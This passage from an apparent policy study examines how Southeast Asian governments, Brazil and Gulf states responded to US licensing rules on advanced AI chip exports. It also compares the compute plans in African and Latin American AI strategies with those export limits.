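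Anwar was talking about where factories could send the chips they make, whereas BIS's licence rule covers who may receive advanced chips and, separately, who may rent them. He voiced concern about that rule but did not refuse to follow it. He was unwilling, however, to let Washington decide what Chinese companies may do in Malaysia with their own technology, which suggests that Malaysia might stop complying if Washington tried to.

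### Indonesia asks for dialogue

Indonesia objected more on principle than Malaysia did, but politely. On 17 November its communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said the country's use of AI chips broke no international law. She described Indonesia as nonaligned and "a friend of the US" and said it tried to understand American concerns, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026).

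Her appeal to international law did not really address the American complaint. BIS claims that chips may reach China in breach of American export law, which a sale can break even if no treaty forbids it. But her argument raises the question of why an Indonesian company should need American permission for something that Indonesian and international law allow.

The next day the government said it was open to "technical dialogue" on how the measure would apply, as CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reports. On 27 November Meutya announced that ministries would agree on a common national position, the government would enforce its existing rules against misuse of digital infrastructure, and officials would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements. She also urged data centres to find out who their customers were and what they used the computing power for.

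These steps add little new law. Indonesia did not announce a permit requirement for chip exports or a register of imports. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, advised the government to examine import data to find out how many AI chips were coming in and which data centres had them. Malaysia was asking the US government for much the same information.

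The strongest criticism came from the press. *Chip diplomacy* (2026), a *Jakarta Post* editorial, warned that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a contest it had little control over.

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, responded on 1 December. He told reporters that the United States looked forward to working with Indonesia and Singapore on secure exports, but that only trusted partners would keep their access.

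### Thailand plays down the effect

Before the rule came out, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said that Chinese investors and American electronics suppliers would keep investing hundreds of billions of baht in Thailand whatever Washington did. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 cited his remarks in *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口*.

The Bank of Thailand was more careful. Its spokesperson, Chayawadee Chai-Anant, said that companies faced extra paperwork rather than a complete ban, but that data-centre investment could suffer and the bank was still assessing the effects, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國收緊AI晶片出口管制*. Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that by 19 November the bank expected the impact to be limited, subject to certain conditions. The foreign minister acknowledged that the measures could affect Thailand's ambition to become a data-centre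 hub, according to Global Times' *US chip curbs cloud Southeast Asia's AI ambitions as China-ASEAN ties deepen*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper with a clear interest in stressing this point.

Thailand's government did less in public than Malaysia's or Singapore's. Thuntee Sukchotrat, who runs a Thai software company, doubted whether Thai regulators were ready. He noted that a customer might use a legal account while a company that needs an American licence benefits. To detect this, officials would have to trace ownership and use without exposing personal data or business secrets.

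Some Thai companies were already doing such checks for commercial reasons. SIS Distribution, a large importer of computer equipment, had turned down orders and rental requests for AI servers worth one billion to ten billion baht after finding links to China. Its managing director, Somchai Sittichaisrichart, said it had to follow American sanctions law strictly because American brands bring in half its sales. Checking the final user could take up to 90 days.

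### No joint position from ASEAN

The rule appeared while Southeast Asian leaders were in Manila for the summit of ASEAN, their regional association. The four countries could easily have protested jointly there, but ASEAN is not known to have adopted a common position on the rule. The Russian news site 72news, relying on another Russian outlet, reported that Anutin had called for an independent ASEAN policy on AI. This report is weak evidence even of his own view, and it does not show that other members agreed.

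ASEAN's members accepted a Chinese proposal to make 2027 a year of cooperation on AI, according to Wong. He mentioned self-driving vehicles and advanced manufacturing as possible subjects and said the plans were at a very early stage. The summit also welcomed a partnership with Japan on AI safety. Because Southeast Asian governments were working with several powers at once, it is hard to read the agreement with China as a reply to BIS.

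The four countries also compete for the same investment. If BIS decides that one of them controls chips well and grants its companies licences faster, the others may lose projects to it. This gives each government a reason to approach Washington separately, although none has said so.

### Brazil considers its options

Brazil's government formed a task force to measure the impact, led by Márcio Elias Rosa, the minister for development and industry, and Esther Dweck, the minister for public management. In a statement, the government stressed that the United States was requiring authorisation rather than banning sales. It said it could not yet estimate the effect on imports.

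Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* says in its headline that President Lula's government was considering a challenge to US restrictions on chip sales. The article is more cautious. Unnamed officials did not rule out negotiating with Washington or contesting the rule, but they had not decided on any response, and the matter had caused no great concern inside the government. They also recognised that American control over the supply of these chips gave Washington a great deal of influence.

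Brazilian industry complained more directly. ABES, which represents about 2,000 software and technology companies, said the rule could put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against the exempt subsidiaries of American ones. It also worried about universities that need advanced computing. ABES asked the government to negotiate with Washington and to cooperate on export controls.

Juliana Antonelli (2026), director of the Brazilian institute Atlantos, accepts that Washington has serious security reasons for the rule, since China could use the chips for military AI. But she argues that the rule also limits Brazil's sovereignty by requiring foreign permission to operate in strategic industries. She compares it with American pressure in 2020 to keep Huawei out of Brazil's 5G networks.

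Brazil may also have less room to resist now than it did over 5G. It held its 5G auction in 2021 without banning Huawei, and Brazilian phone companies could keep buying the Huawei equipment they already used. But Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Chinese customers want Huawei's chips too.

### How much the five countries could lose

The sums at stake are large, although the published figures measure different things. All three in this table cover January to September 2026.

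| Country | Investment | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | RM123.5 billion | Approved data-centre and cloud projects, 35% of all approved investment |
| Thailand | About 1 trillion baht | 111 AI-related projects, out of 1.71 trillion baht in applications for investment incentives |
| Indonesia | Rp195.7 trillion ($10.7 billion) | A category made up largely of data centres, 12.7% of all investment |
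| Singapore | No estimate | The government was still consulting companies in late November |
| Brazil | No estimate | Neither the government nor ABES had calculated the investment at risk |

None of these figures is a forecast of losses. Many data centres use no restricted chips, and American-owned ones can still get them without a licence. Amir said that Western companies dominated the largest facilities in Malaysia and used them mainly for their own needs.

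The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, Malaysia's economic growth would be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027, for example 4.81% instead of 5%. This scenario assumed that data-centre operations would be disrupted for six months and that companies would postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. CIMB still expected Malaysia to lose more than any other country in Southeast Asia because it has the most AI capacity in operation and many more projects on the way.

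For Thailand, the limit on renting chips to Chinese companies may matter more than the licence for importing them. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) identifies the rental limit as the main way the rule could affect the country's planned data centres. Brazil has a similar worry about a complex at Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, with ties to TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The rule does not block the project itself, whose first phase is still under construction, but computing power for ByteDance's generative AI would not qualify for the exemption for recommendation systems.

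In Thailand, the exemption for American-owned recipients could raise costs for other operators and give American cloud companies an advantage, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). That advantage is not secure, because on 20 November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. If he imposed it, the five countries could lose some of the investment that BIS had exempted.

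### Obedience for the sake of supply

These responses best fit self-interest, one of Ian Hurd's three reasons for following a rule. Johari told operators to comply because they wanted to buy the chips. SIS Distribution turned away customers because half its sales depended on American brands. Brazilian officials said much more about how much of the supply Washington controlled than about whether it was right.

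This interest is mixed with fear of punishment. Fulcrum warns that a country caught helping chips reach China could face American sanctions that cut it off from advanced technology and deter other investors. BIS has also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion. When Malaysia tells a data centre to drop a blacklisted tenant, it may be both protecting future sales and avoiding punishment.

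Some responses suggest some agreement with the purpose of the controls. Singapore does not want to be a channel for illegal trade, and Johari said that companies should respect rules by which other countries protect strategic technology. But neither position goes as far as accepting that the United States may choose which countries need its permission. Wong came closest to addressing that question, and he declined to enforce the controls for Washington.

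The lack of open protest is poor evidence that these governments accept the rule. BIS considers a government's cooperation when deciding on licences, so a minister who attacked the rule might hurt local companies. Singapore also faced a 25 November proposal for new American tariffs of up to 20%. Poland could criticise the AI Diffusion Rule more freely in 2025 because the rule had not yet taken effect and the American administration was about to leave office.

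Promises to comply have also required little sacrifice so far. If Nvidia has stopped shipping to Southeast Asia, operators there have few new chips to divert. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Some will have to choose between those customers and their future supply of American chips. Malaysia may not be able to tell which its operators chose, because in late November it had no details of their customers in China.

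## Chip access in return for alignment

The five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 offered to cooperate after the rule was written, whereas the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia bargained beforehand. The two Gulf states made political, commercial and security commitments, and in return the United States let them buy chips it had long withheld, an arrangement called conditional access.

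### What each side trades

A buyer can offer to remove Chinese equipment, invest in the United States, guard its chips against theft and resale, and report to American officials on who uses them. In return, Washington can grant a licence, allow more chips, decide faster, or drop the licence requirement for particular buyers.

The AI Diffusion Rule included a modest version of this exchange, in which a middle-tier government could double its country's chip cap by giving assurances that it would protect the chips. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) considered what would happen if Washington instead bargained country by country, which would let it ask for things unrelated to chips, such as lower tariffs, higher military spending or lighter regulation of American technology companies. Carnegie warned that the government lacked the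 staff to negotiate dozens of such deals, so officials might give away valuable technology for minor concessions or hold up exports that nobody had meant to stop.

The two sides take different risks. A company that removes its Huawei equipment has fully met its side of the deal and would need years to reverse the decision. But the chips arrive in batches, and Washington can block the next one, so a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier needs American approval for every new generation. The buyer can slow its investments if Washington backs out, but no other supplier can provide comparable chips in large numbers.

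### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

The best-known bargain began with G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of its royal family. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

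G42 also promised American lawmakers that it would sell its Chinese investments, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Its break with Huawei allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

The chips took much longer. G42 got its own licence for Nvidia's newest chips in November 2025, almost two years after Xiao announced the break with China. The Biden administration had spent months helping to broker the Microsoft deal but never reached a broader agreement with the UAE's government. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the wait for licences frustrated both Microsoft and G42.

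### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited Riyadh and Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and announced AI partnerships with both governments. According to the White House, the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

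The main project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are among the companies developing its first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get 100,000 of them each year, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest.

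The UAE had also pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) describes this as money for AI infrastructure, but Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) says it also covers energy and manufacturing. The whole sum therefore can't be counted as payment for chips, and some of the investments would probably have gone ahead without a chip agreement.

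Saudi Arabia's bargain centres on Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched that same month. Nvidia planned to supply it with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Humain has publicly promised not to buy from Huawei.

### Announced, licensed and delivered

Announcements about Gulf data centres often mention hundreds of thousands of chips, but the first licences were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent. Business Recorder valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion.

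Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the licence covered less than 6% of its plan. G42's licence covered 35% of the chips it would have received in one year under the agreement Reuters described.

American companies had obtained separate licences for their own projects in the UAE. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had computing power there equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and had permission to add the equivalent of 60,400 more. Smith said the company had to meet "very strict conditions".

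| Buyer | Plan | Licensed in November 2025 | Reported deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year, according to Reuters | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Unclear |
| Humain | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | First shipment in late 2025, number undisclosed |

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the company's first shipment of Nvidia AI chips on LinkedIn, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. By September 2026 Humain was running a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 systems, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that AMD chips were also running there by the end of August.

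The UAE waited longer. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that a "first batch" of Nvidia chips had arrived (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). He must have meant the first under the new partnership, since Microsoft already had Nvidia chips in the country. He did not say how many chips had arrived or who received them. The recipient may not have been G42, because another Emirati company, Aleria, had completed an agreement with Nvidia in March.

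Humain's latest expansion adds about 27,000 chips. Some 6,000 are due to be installed from late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027, though the later chips still depend on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). With the original 18,000, the total would be 45,000, so Humain would need approvals beyond its 2025 licence unless its customers obtain some of them. Humain, a Saudi company, would own the data centres, but an unnamed American client is to use 50 of the 84 megawatts, almost 60% of the new capacity.

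### The UAE's list of approved buyers

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced individual licences for some buyers in the UAE with a list of approved organisations, and it kept the list in the November 2026 rule. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, qualify, but state-owned companies do not qualify automatically.

BIS named ten companies, eight of them American: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The other two are G42 and Core42, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to stay on the list. BIS did not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve.

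This condition is in tension with the UAE's aims. The government wants "sovereign" AI for sensitive work such as health care and defence, so that the data is governed by its own laws rather than by a foreign cloud provider. Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, estimates that about 30% of the work needs such protection. Aleria is not on the list, and the two Emirati companies that are may have to change nationality to stay on it.

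Other companies can apply to join. The Secretary of Commerce must decide on each application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. It made all these changes without inviting public comment, and it could reverse them in the same way.

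The Gulf's supply also depends on events its governments cannot influence. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, warned that turmoil at Nvidia could complicate Emirati and Saudi plans because both countries had bet so heavily on one company. Two days later, Trump threatened to tax American companies' data centres abroad, which would affect the companies that were supposed to receive four-fifths of the UAE's chips. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, saw this uncertainty as a possible advantage for Gulf technology companies.

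### Export packages for other countries

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, could make similar bargains available to countries without a sovereign wealth fund. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular countries or regions. The government can back selected packages with loans, guarantees and other help.

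Financing would remove one obstacle for a country like Kenya, but the packages must still comply with export controls. The buyer would also become dependent on its supplier. The Carnegie Endowment, which favours promoting American AI abroad, notes that leaving an established cloud system would require new infrastructure, software and skills. It also sees an advantage in the United States being able to limit computing power supplied through the cloud when it needs to, though a government buying such a package might consider this its main drawback.

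### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to coordinate the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among friendly countries. By February 2026 its members included Australia, Greece, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, according to The Siasat Daily's *India joins US-led strategic alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The Netherlands was among the countries named at the launch but is not on that list.

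India was left out of Pax Silica at first, which surprised many Indians. It was then in a trade dispute with Washington, and Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration* notes that the two countries had settled the broad framework of a trade deal by the time India joined on 20 February 2026. India's record on protecting technology had hardly changed in the ten weeks before it joined. The timing therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the trade dispute mattered more than that record.

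At the signing ceremony, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the members were rejecting "weaponized dependency". CIOL's *India Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Coalition* reports that officials did not explain in detail how the group would operate. Joining gave India no obvious right to more chips, since BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and Indian buyers generally needed no licence.

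On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect sensitive technology from theft, unauthorised transfer and hostile takeovers, and to set up working groups, according to Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US*. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they would treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared effort.

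A day after Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, BIS released the text of the rule that requires licences for chips sent there. Saudi Arabia did not sign, although Humain had held a licence for a year. Membership in Pax Silica therefore neither guarantees access to chips nor is required for it.

### Malaysia's trade agreement

The United States has also written export controls into trade agreements. On 26 October 2025, Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an agreement in Kuala Lumpur that committed Malaysia to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. The United States kept a 19% tariff on most Malaysian goods but exempted many products.

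This obligation is broader than a condition on a chip licence. A data-centre company can avoid licence conditions by not buying the chips, but a trade agreement binds the government and covers companies that never sought the chips. The agreement also refers to controls that Washington sets alone and can change later.

Critics in Malaysia focused on this loss of control. The former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad accused Anwar of giving away the country's independence, and opposition politicians made similar charges. The government replied that Malaysia would act under its own laws and only where it shared the American concern. Alignment with Washington can also strain a country's relations with Beijing. China's commerce ministry expressed serious concern about the agreement in November 2025.

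The agreement's legal force is doubtful. It was to take effect only after both governments completed their domestic procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, which removed much of Malaysia's reason for signing. In March, press reports quoted Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as calling the agreement null and void.

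### Whether other countries can earn access

Conditional access might make American control more acceptable to governments by showing them that they can improve their position. G42's history gives this some support. The company dropped its Chinese suppliers and later gained an American partner, a licence and a temporary exemption. BIS also credited the UAE with leading its region in controlling sensitive trade when it promoted the country in July 2026.

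The Diffusion Rule did not state how a country could move into its top tier. The Carnegie Endowment recommended adding a route, partly to reduce the perception that American policy was meant to exclude the Global South permanently. When India later joined Pax Silica, its information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, credited the trust India had earned through its conduct of foreign policy.

Another government can follow these examples only if it knows what the United States requires. The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the Gulf licences without publishing them, and people familiar with the deals declined to describe the conditions to Bloomberg. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf, partly on the grounds that these deals were likely to set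 a precedent for other regions. BIS's criteria for joining the UAE list include a company's record of compliance, but also American foreign policy interests, which an applicant can do little about.

Singapore is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that good conduct earns access. It has its own export controls, has prosecuted suspected fraud involving AI servers and has joined Pax Silica, yet BIS put it under a new licence requirement. Unlisted buyers in the UAE, which BIS calls a "critical global commercial and logistics hub", also need licences, but they get a presumption of approval that buyers in Singapore lack. Singapore's own role as a trading hub may therefore not fully explain its treatment.

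### What wealth and loyalty can buy

BIS's explanation of the July rule suggests that more than security was involved. It cited the UAE's export controls and defence partnership, but also the country's role in Operation Epic Fury (an American military campaign in the Middle East) and Emirati investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. Few governments could offer anything similar. The UAE's later pledge averages $140 billion a year, roughly the annual output of Kenya's economy.

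Private interests may also have played a part. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that, shortly before the UAE's chip agreement, MGX had agreed to use $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Trump's family. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was explicitly offered in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. Still, a government that lost out could reasonably doubt that officials had judged the UAE on security alone.

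Security did influence the terms somewhat. Officials who worried about the Gulf's ties to China objected, the first licences were far smaller than the announced plans, and the UAE's chips took a year to arrive. Money and political loyalty probably helped the two governments get negotiations, but security concerns then limited what they got. The public conditions concern who receives the chips and whether China could obtain them. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor the July rule limits how powerful or dangerous a model the buyers may train.

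The Carnegie Endowment criticised Washington for concentrating on "a handful of wealthy dictatorships" and overlooking larger developing countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. It proposed supporting data centres there in return for secure facilities, cooperation on export controls and the removal of Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems. Poorer governments could afford to meet many of these conditions, especially with American financing. In November 2026, however, Washington imposed a licence requirement on Brazil and Indonesia without offering a comparable package.

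Governments without special deals have mostly complained about their own treatment. India and Israel, for example, objected to their place under the Diffusion Rule but did not ask Washington to stop making exceptions. None of the five newly licensed countries is known to have protested publicly about the UAE's better terms, though all five now need BIS's goodwill.

For a nonaligned country, the political conditions may be harder to accept than the technical ones. Otaiba said that the UAE had chosen American technology and was "not hedging". Indonesia could let inspectors into its data centres and still call itself nonaligned, but it could not promise the same as Otaiba without changing its foreign policy.

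## What African and Latin American AI strategies ask for, and who can supply it

Few governments in Africa or Latin America could make a deal like the UAE's, but most do not need to. BIS requires no licence to send advanced chips to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Mexico or Chile. Exports to Brazil have needed one since November 2026, and BIS presumes it will approve applications for the country group that includes Egypt. Only buyers in arms-embargoed countries, such as Sudan, Zimbabwe and Cuba, should expect a refusal. If governments in these regions still felt that chip controls were holding them back, they would probably have said so in their AI strategies.

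### What African governments ask for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists the main barriers to AI in Africa as low internet use, a lack of computing platforms, too little training data, and a shortage of skills. It also mentions low investment, but it does not list export controls as a barrier.

Electricity is a recurring concern, because power cuts are common in most African countries and data centres often depend on generators. Africa has 15% of the world's people but had only 1.8% of its large data centres in 2023, and the African Union estimates that existing facilities meet about a tenth of the continent's demand. Using computers abroad only partly solves the problem, because slow connections and laws on where data may be sent make it difficult for researchers.

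The strategy came out six months before the AI Diffusion Rule, when there was little reason to worry about chip caps. The Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a better test of concern about them, because representatives of 52 countries signed it in Kigali on 4 April 2025, six weeks before companies were due to start complying with the rule. The declaration does not mention export controls.

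The signatories promised "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure", regional data centres, and affordable computing for universities and start-ups. They set no target for the number of chips. They also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund with public, private and philanthropic money, but did not say who would contribute how much.

National plans have similar priorities. Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Rwanda's 2023 policy includes computing capacity among its six priorities, along with skills and data.

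The silence about export controls is still weaker evidence than it looks. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) observes that the African Union treats missing infrastructure as a reason to act and uses its AI policy to mobilise resources. A government looking for money will naturally stress problems that donors and investors can solve, such as the lack of a data centre, rather than American law, which they cannot change.

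Kenya's experience suggests that electricity is also a constraint. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to a gigawatt, about two-fifths of Kenya's peak electricity demand. Microsoft needed no licence to send chips to Kenya, but the project has stalled, according to *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026). Morocco plans to start larger, with a 500-megawatt site near Casablanca.

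### Cassava's twelve thousand chips

The most closely watched African project belongs to Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. In early 2025 it announced a plan to install Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco, at a cost of up to $720 million. TechCentral reported that South Africa was due to get the first 3,000 by June.

That November, Masiyiwa said Cassava had acquired 12,000 Nvidia chips (Mzekandaba, 2025, *Cassava's Cape-based AI factory makes headway*). Six months later, the head of its South African business still described deploying 12,000 to 13,000 chips as an aspiration, and told ITWeb that the pace would depend on demand, investment and capacity. Masiyiwa may have been referring to an agreement to buy the chips.

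TOP500 (2026), an independent ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, placed Cassava's Cape Town machine 36th in June 2026. The machine's processor count implies about 1,984 Nvidia H200s. Cassava put the number at more than 2,000 in November, about two-thirds of what it had planned to have in South Africa seventeen months earlier.

Demand has filled Cassava's Cape Town site, according to Popa (2026) in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Cassava is reportedly asking investors in the Middle East and the United States for as much as $1 billion, mostly to buy more chips. The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* describes the earlier $720 million as an estimate of what the programme needs, most of which Cassava may still have to raise.

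Cassava now hopes to have 40,000 chips across Africa by 2030. Its first plan implied a cost of $60,000 per chip, including supporting infrastructure, and at that rate 40,000 would cost $2.4 billion. Bannier reports in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* that they would also need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. A proposed second South African site, in Johannesburg, has room for 20 megawatts but no confirmed opening date. Cassava's managers attribute the uncertainty to money, capacity and competing priorities. They have a commercial reason not to criticise Nvidia or Washington, but export controls probably didn't cause the delay, because South African buyers needed no licence during this period.

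### Brazil's two supercomputers

Brazil has more money for AI than any other country in Latin America. Its national plan provides for 23 billion reais of investment between 2024 and 2028, Lusa (2026) reports. The plan originally called for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, according to LNCC's *Final Version*, a summary by the national laboratory that will use the machine. By August 2026, President Lula was aiming for one in the top ten.

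*RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026) reports that Brazil's government chose a site near Natal, in the north-east, for an AI supercomputer and will pay just over 1 billion reais for it from the national science fund. Science minister Luciana Santos said that 60% of Brazil's AI processing takes place abroad and that the machine would let Brazil do it at home.

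FACC, the foundation buying the machine for the laboratory, justifies the purchase in its tender document, *Termo de Referência* (2026). It says that depending on foreign computers raises costs, limits available capacity, and could leave Brazil technologically dependent in a strategic field. The justification does not mention export controls, which did not yet restrict sales to Brazil.

The foundation requires bidders not only to supply hardware but also to commit to training Brazilian staff, transferring technology and helping to develop Brazilian AI software. Bidders can earn extra points by sharing the designs of their older servers, so that Brazil could one day combine chips from different manufacturers. This would make it easier to change suppliers, which matters more now that the US government can refuse a licence for the next upgrade.

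The machine is supposed to perform 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 million trillion calculations a second, on 16-bit numbers. Twenty of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 1,440 chips in total, deliver exactly that, according to Nvidia's headline figures. El Destape's *Brasil lanza una licitación millonaria para construir una de las diez supercomputadoras* cites Brazilian media reports that only Nvidia can meet the requirements. The matching figures fit those reports but could be a coincidence, and the tender accepts other kinds of AI processor.

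Press comparisons exaggerate how much Brazil would gain. El Observador's *De la mano de China, Sudamérica construye una de las computadoras* puts the laboratory's existing supercomputer, Santos Dumont, at about 20 petaflops, which would make the new one 360 times as powerful. But the 20-petaflop figure is for higher-precision calculations. According to BeBeez, the largest section of Santos Dumont has 62 units with four H100s each. Measured the same way as the new machine, those 248 chips alone provide about 490 petaflops, so the new machine would be at most about 15 times as powerful.

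*Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the foundation postponed choosing a supplier from 8 October to 4 November 2026, after the presidential run-off. BIS announced its licence rule eleven days after the new date. The rule covers this purchase even if the supplier is American, because the laboratory receiving the chips is Brazilian.

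Brazil is also buying from China. Its national research network is working with Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek on a second centre in Rio de Janeiro, due to open in July 2027. The government expects to spend 1.276 billion reais on it over five years, more than on the larger machine in the north-east. The two sums are hard to compare because the Chinese project includes developing language models in Portuguese and Spanish and training 3,000 people. Both companies have been on the US export blacklist since 2019.

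A smaller part of the package, 125 million reais, is for designing chips with RISC-V, a freely available set of basic processor instructions. Brazil expects this to take 10 to 15 years. The work could reduce the country's dependence on foreign designs, but Brazil would still need a foreign factory to make advanced chips.

### Mexico, Chile and a regional model

Mexico announced a comparable machine, Coatlicue, in November 2025. The government planned to spend 6 billion pesos on 14,480 graphics processors and expected construction to take about two years. It presented Coatlicue as a public facility for research, weather forecasting and government data, with some capacity for companies.

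Chile's main plans deal with data centres and the conditions for building them. Its national data-centre plan of 2024 is meant to steer companies to places with enough electricity and water, after disputes over how much water a planned Google site in Santiago would use. Chile also leads Latam-GPT, a language model that institutions from about fifteen countries developed using Latin American texts. They released it in February 2026 after spending about $550,000.

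The institutions behind Latam-GPT kept the cost down by adapting Llama 3.1, which Meta gives away, and training it on Amazon's cloud. A planned computer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, with 96 Nvidia H200 chips, would let them do more of the work in the region. Latam-GPT shows that a group of countries can develop a language model with very few chips of their own, though its developers relied on two American companies.

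Regional declarations focus on matters other than access to AI chips. The 2023 Santiago Declaration, in which 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries took part, is mostly about ethical principles, regulation and cooperation.

### The plans beside the American limits

All of these projects would have fitted within the Diffusion Rule's caps. In the table, every chip counts as an H100, except for Brazil, where the figure is based on planned performance.

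| Project | Size | Share of one country's default cap for 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Tarapacá, Chile | 96 chips | 0.2% |
| Cassava, Cape Town | 1,984 chips | 4% |
| Brazil's supercomputer | Equal to 3,640–7,280 H100s | 7–15% |
| Coatlicue, Mexico | 14,480 chips | 29% |
| Cassava's aim for 2030, if spread evenly over five countries | 8,000 chips in each | 16% |

Brazil's share is a range because Nvidia's headline figures include the speedup from letting the chip skip some calculations involving zeros. BIS does not count that speedup, so the lower number applies if Brazil's figure includes it. Newer chips would raise the other shares. For instance, Coatlicue would use about 66% of the cap if Mexico bought B200s.

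The yearly exemption of about 1,700 H100s per buyer would have helped fewer of them. Tarapacá would have qualified easily, but Cassava would have needed a licence for Cape Town or had to spread its purchase over two years.

These figures suggest that American limits on chip exports do not constrain most African and Latin American countries, because their projects run short of money or electricity first. That could change as they overcome those problems. Brazil already had a site, a budget and a tender when BIS imposed its licence requirement, and it now has a reason to care about export controls that does not appear in its planning documents.

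### Renting, buying and sharing

For most users, the quickest way to get computing power is to rent it from an American cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own 59% of the world's capacity in the largest data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A developer in Lagos needs no licence to rent from them, but must pay in a foreign currency and may be far from the nearest suitable chips. ITWeb Brainstorm reports that Zindi, an African data-science competition platform, found that about 95% of its members used laptops without graphics processors or relied on Google Colab, a cloud service with a free version.

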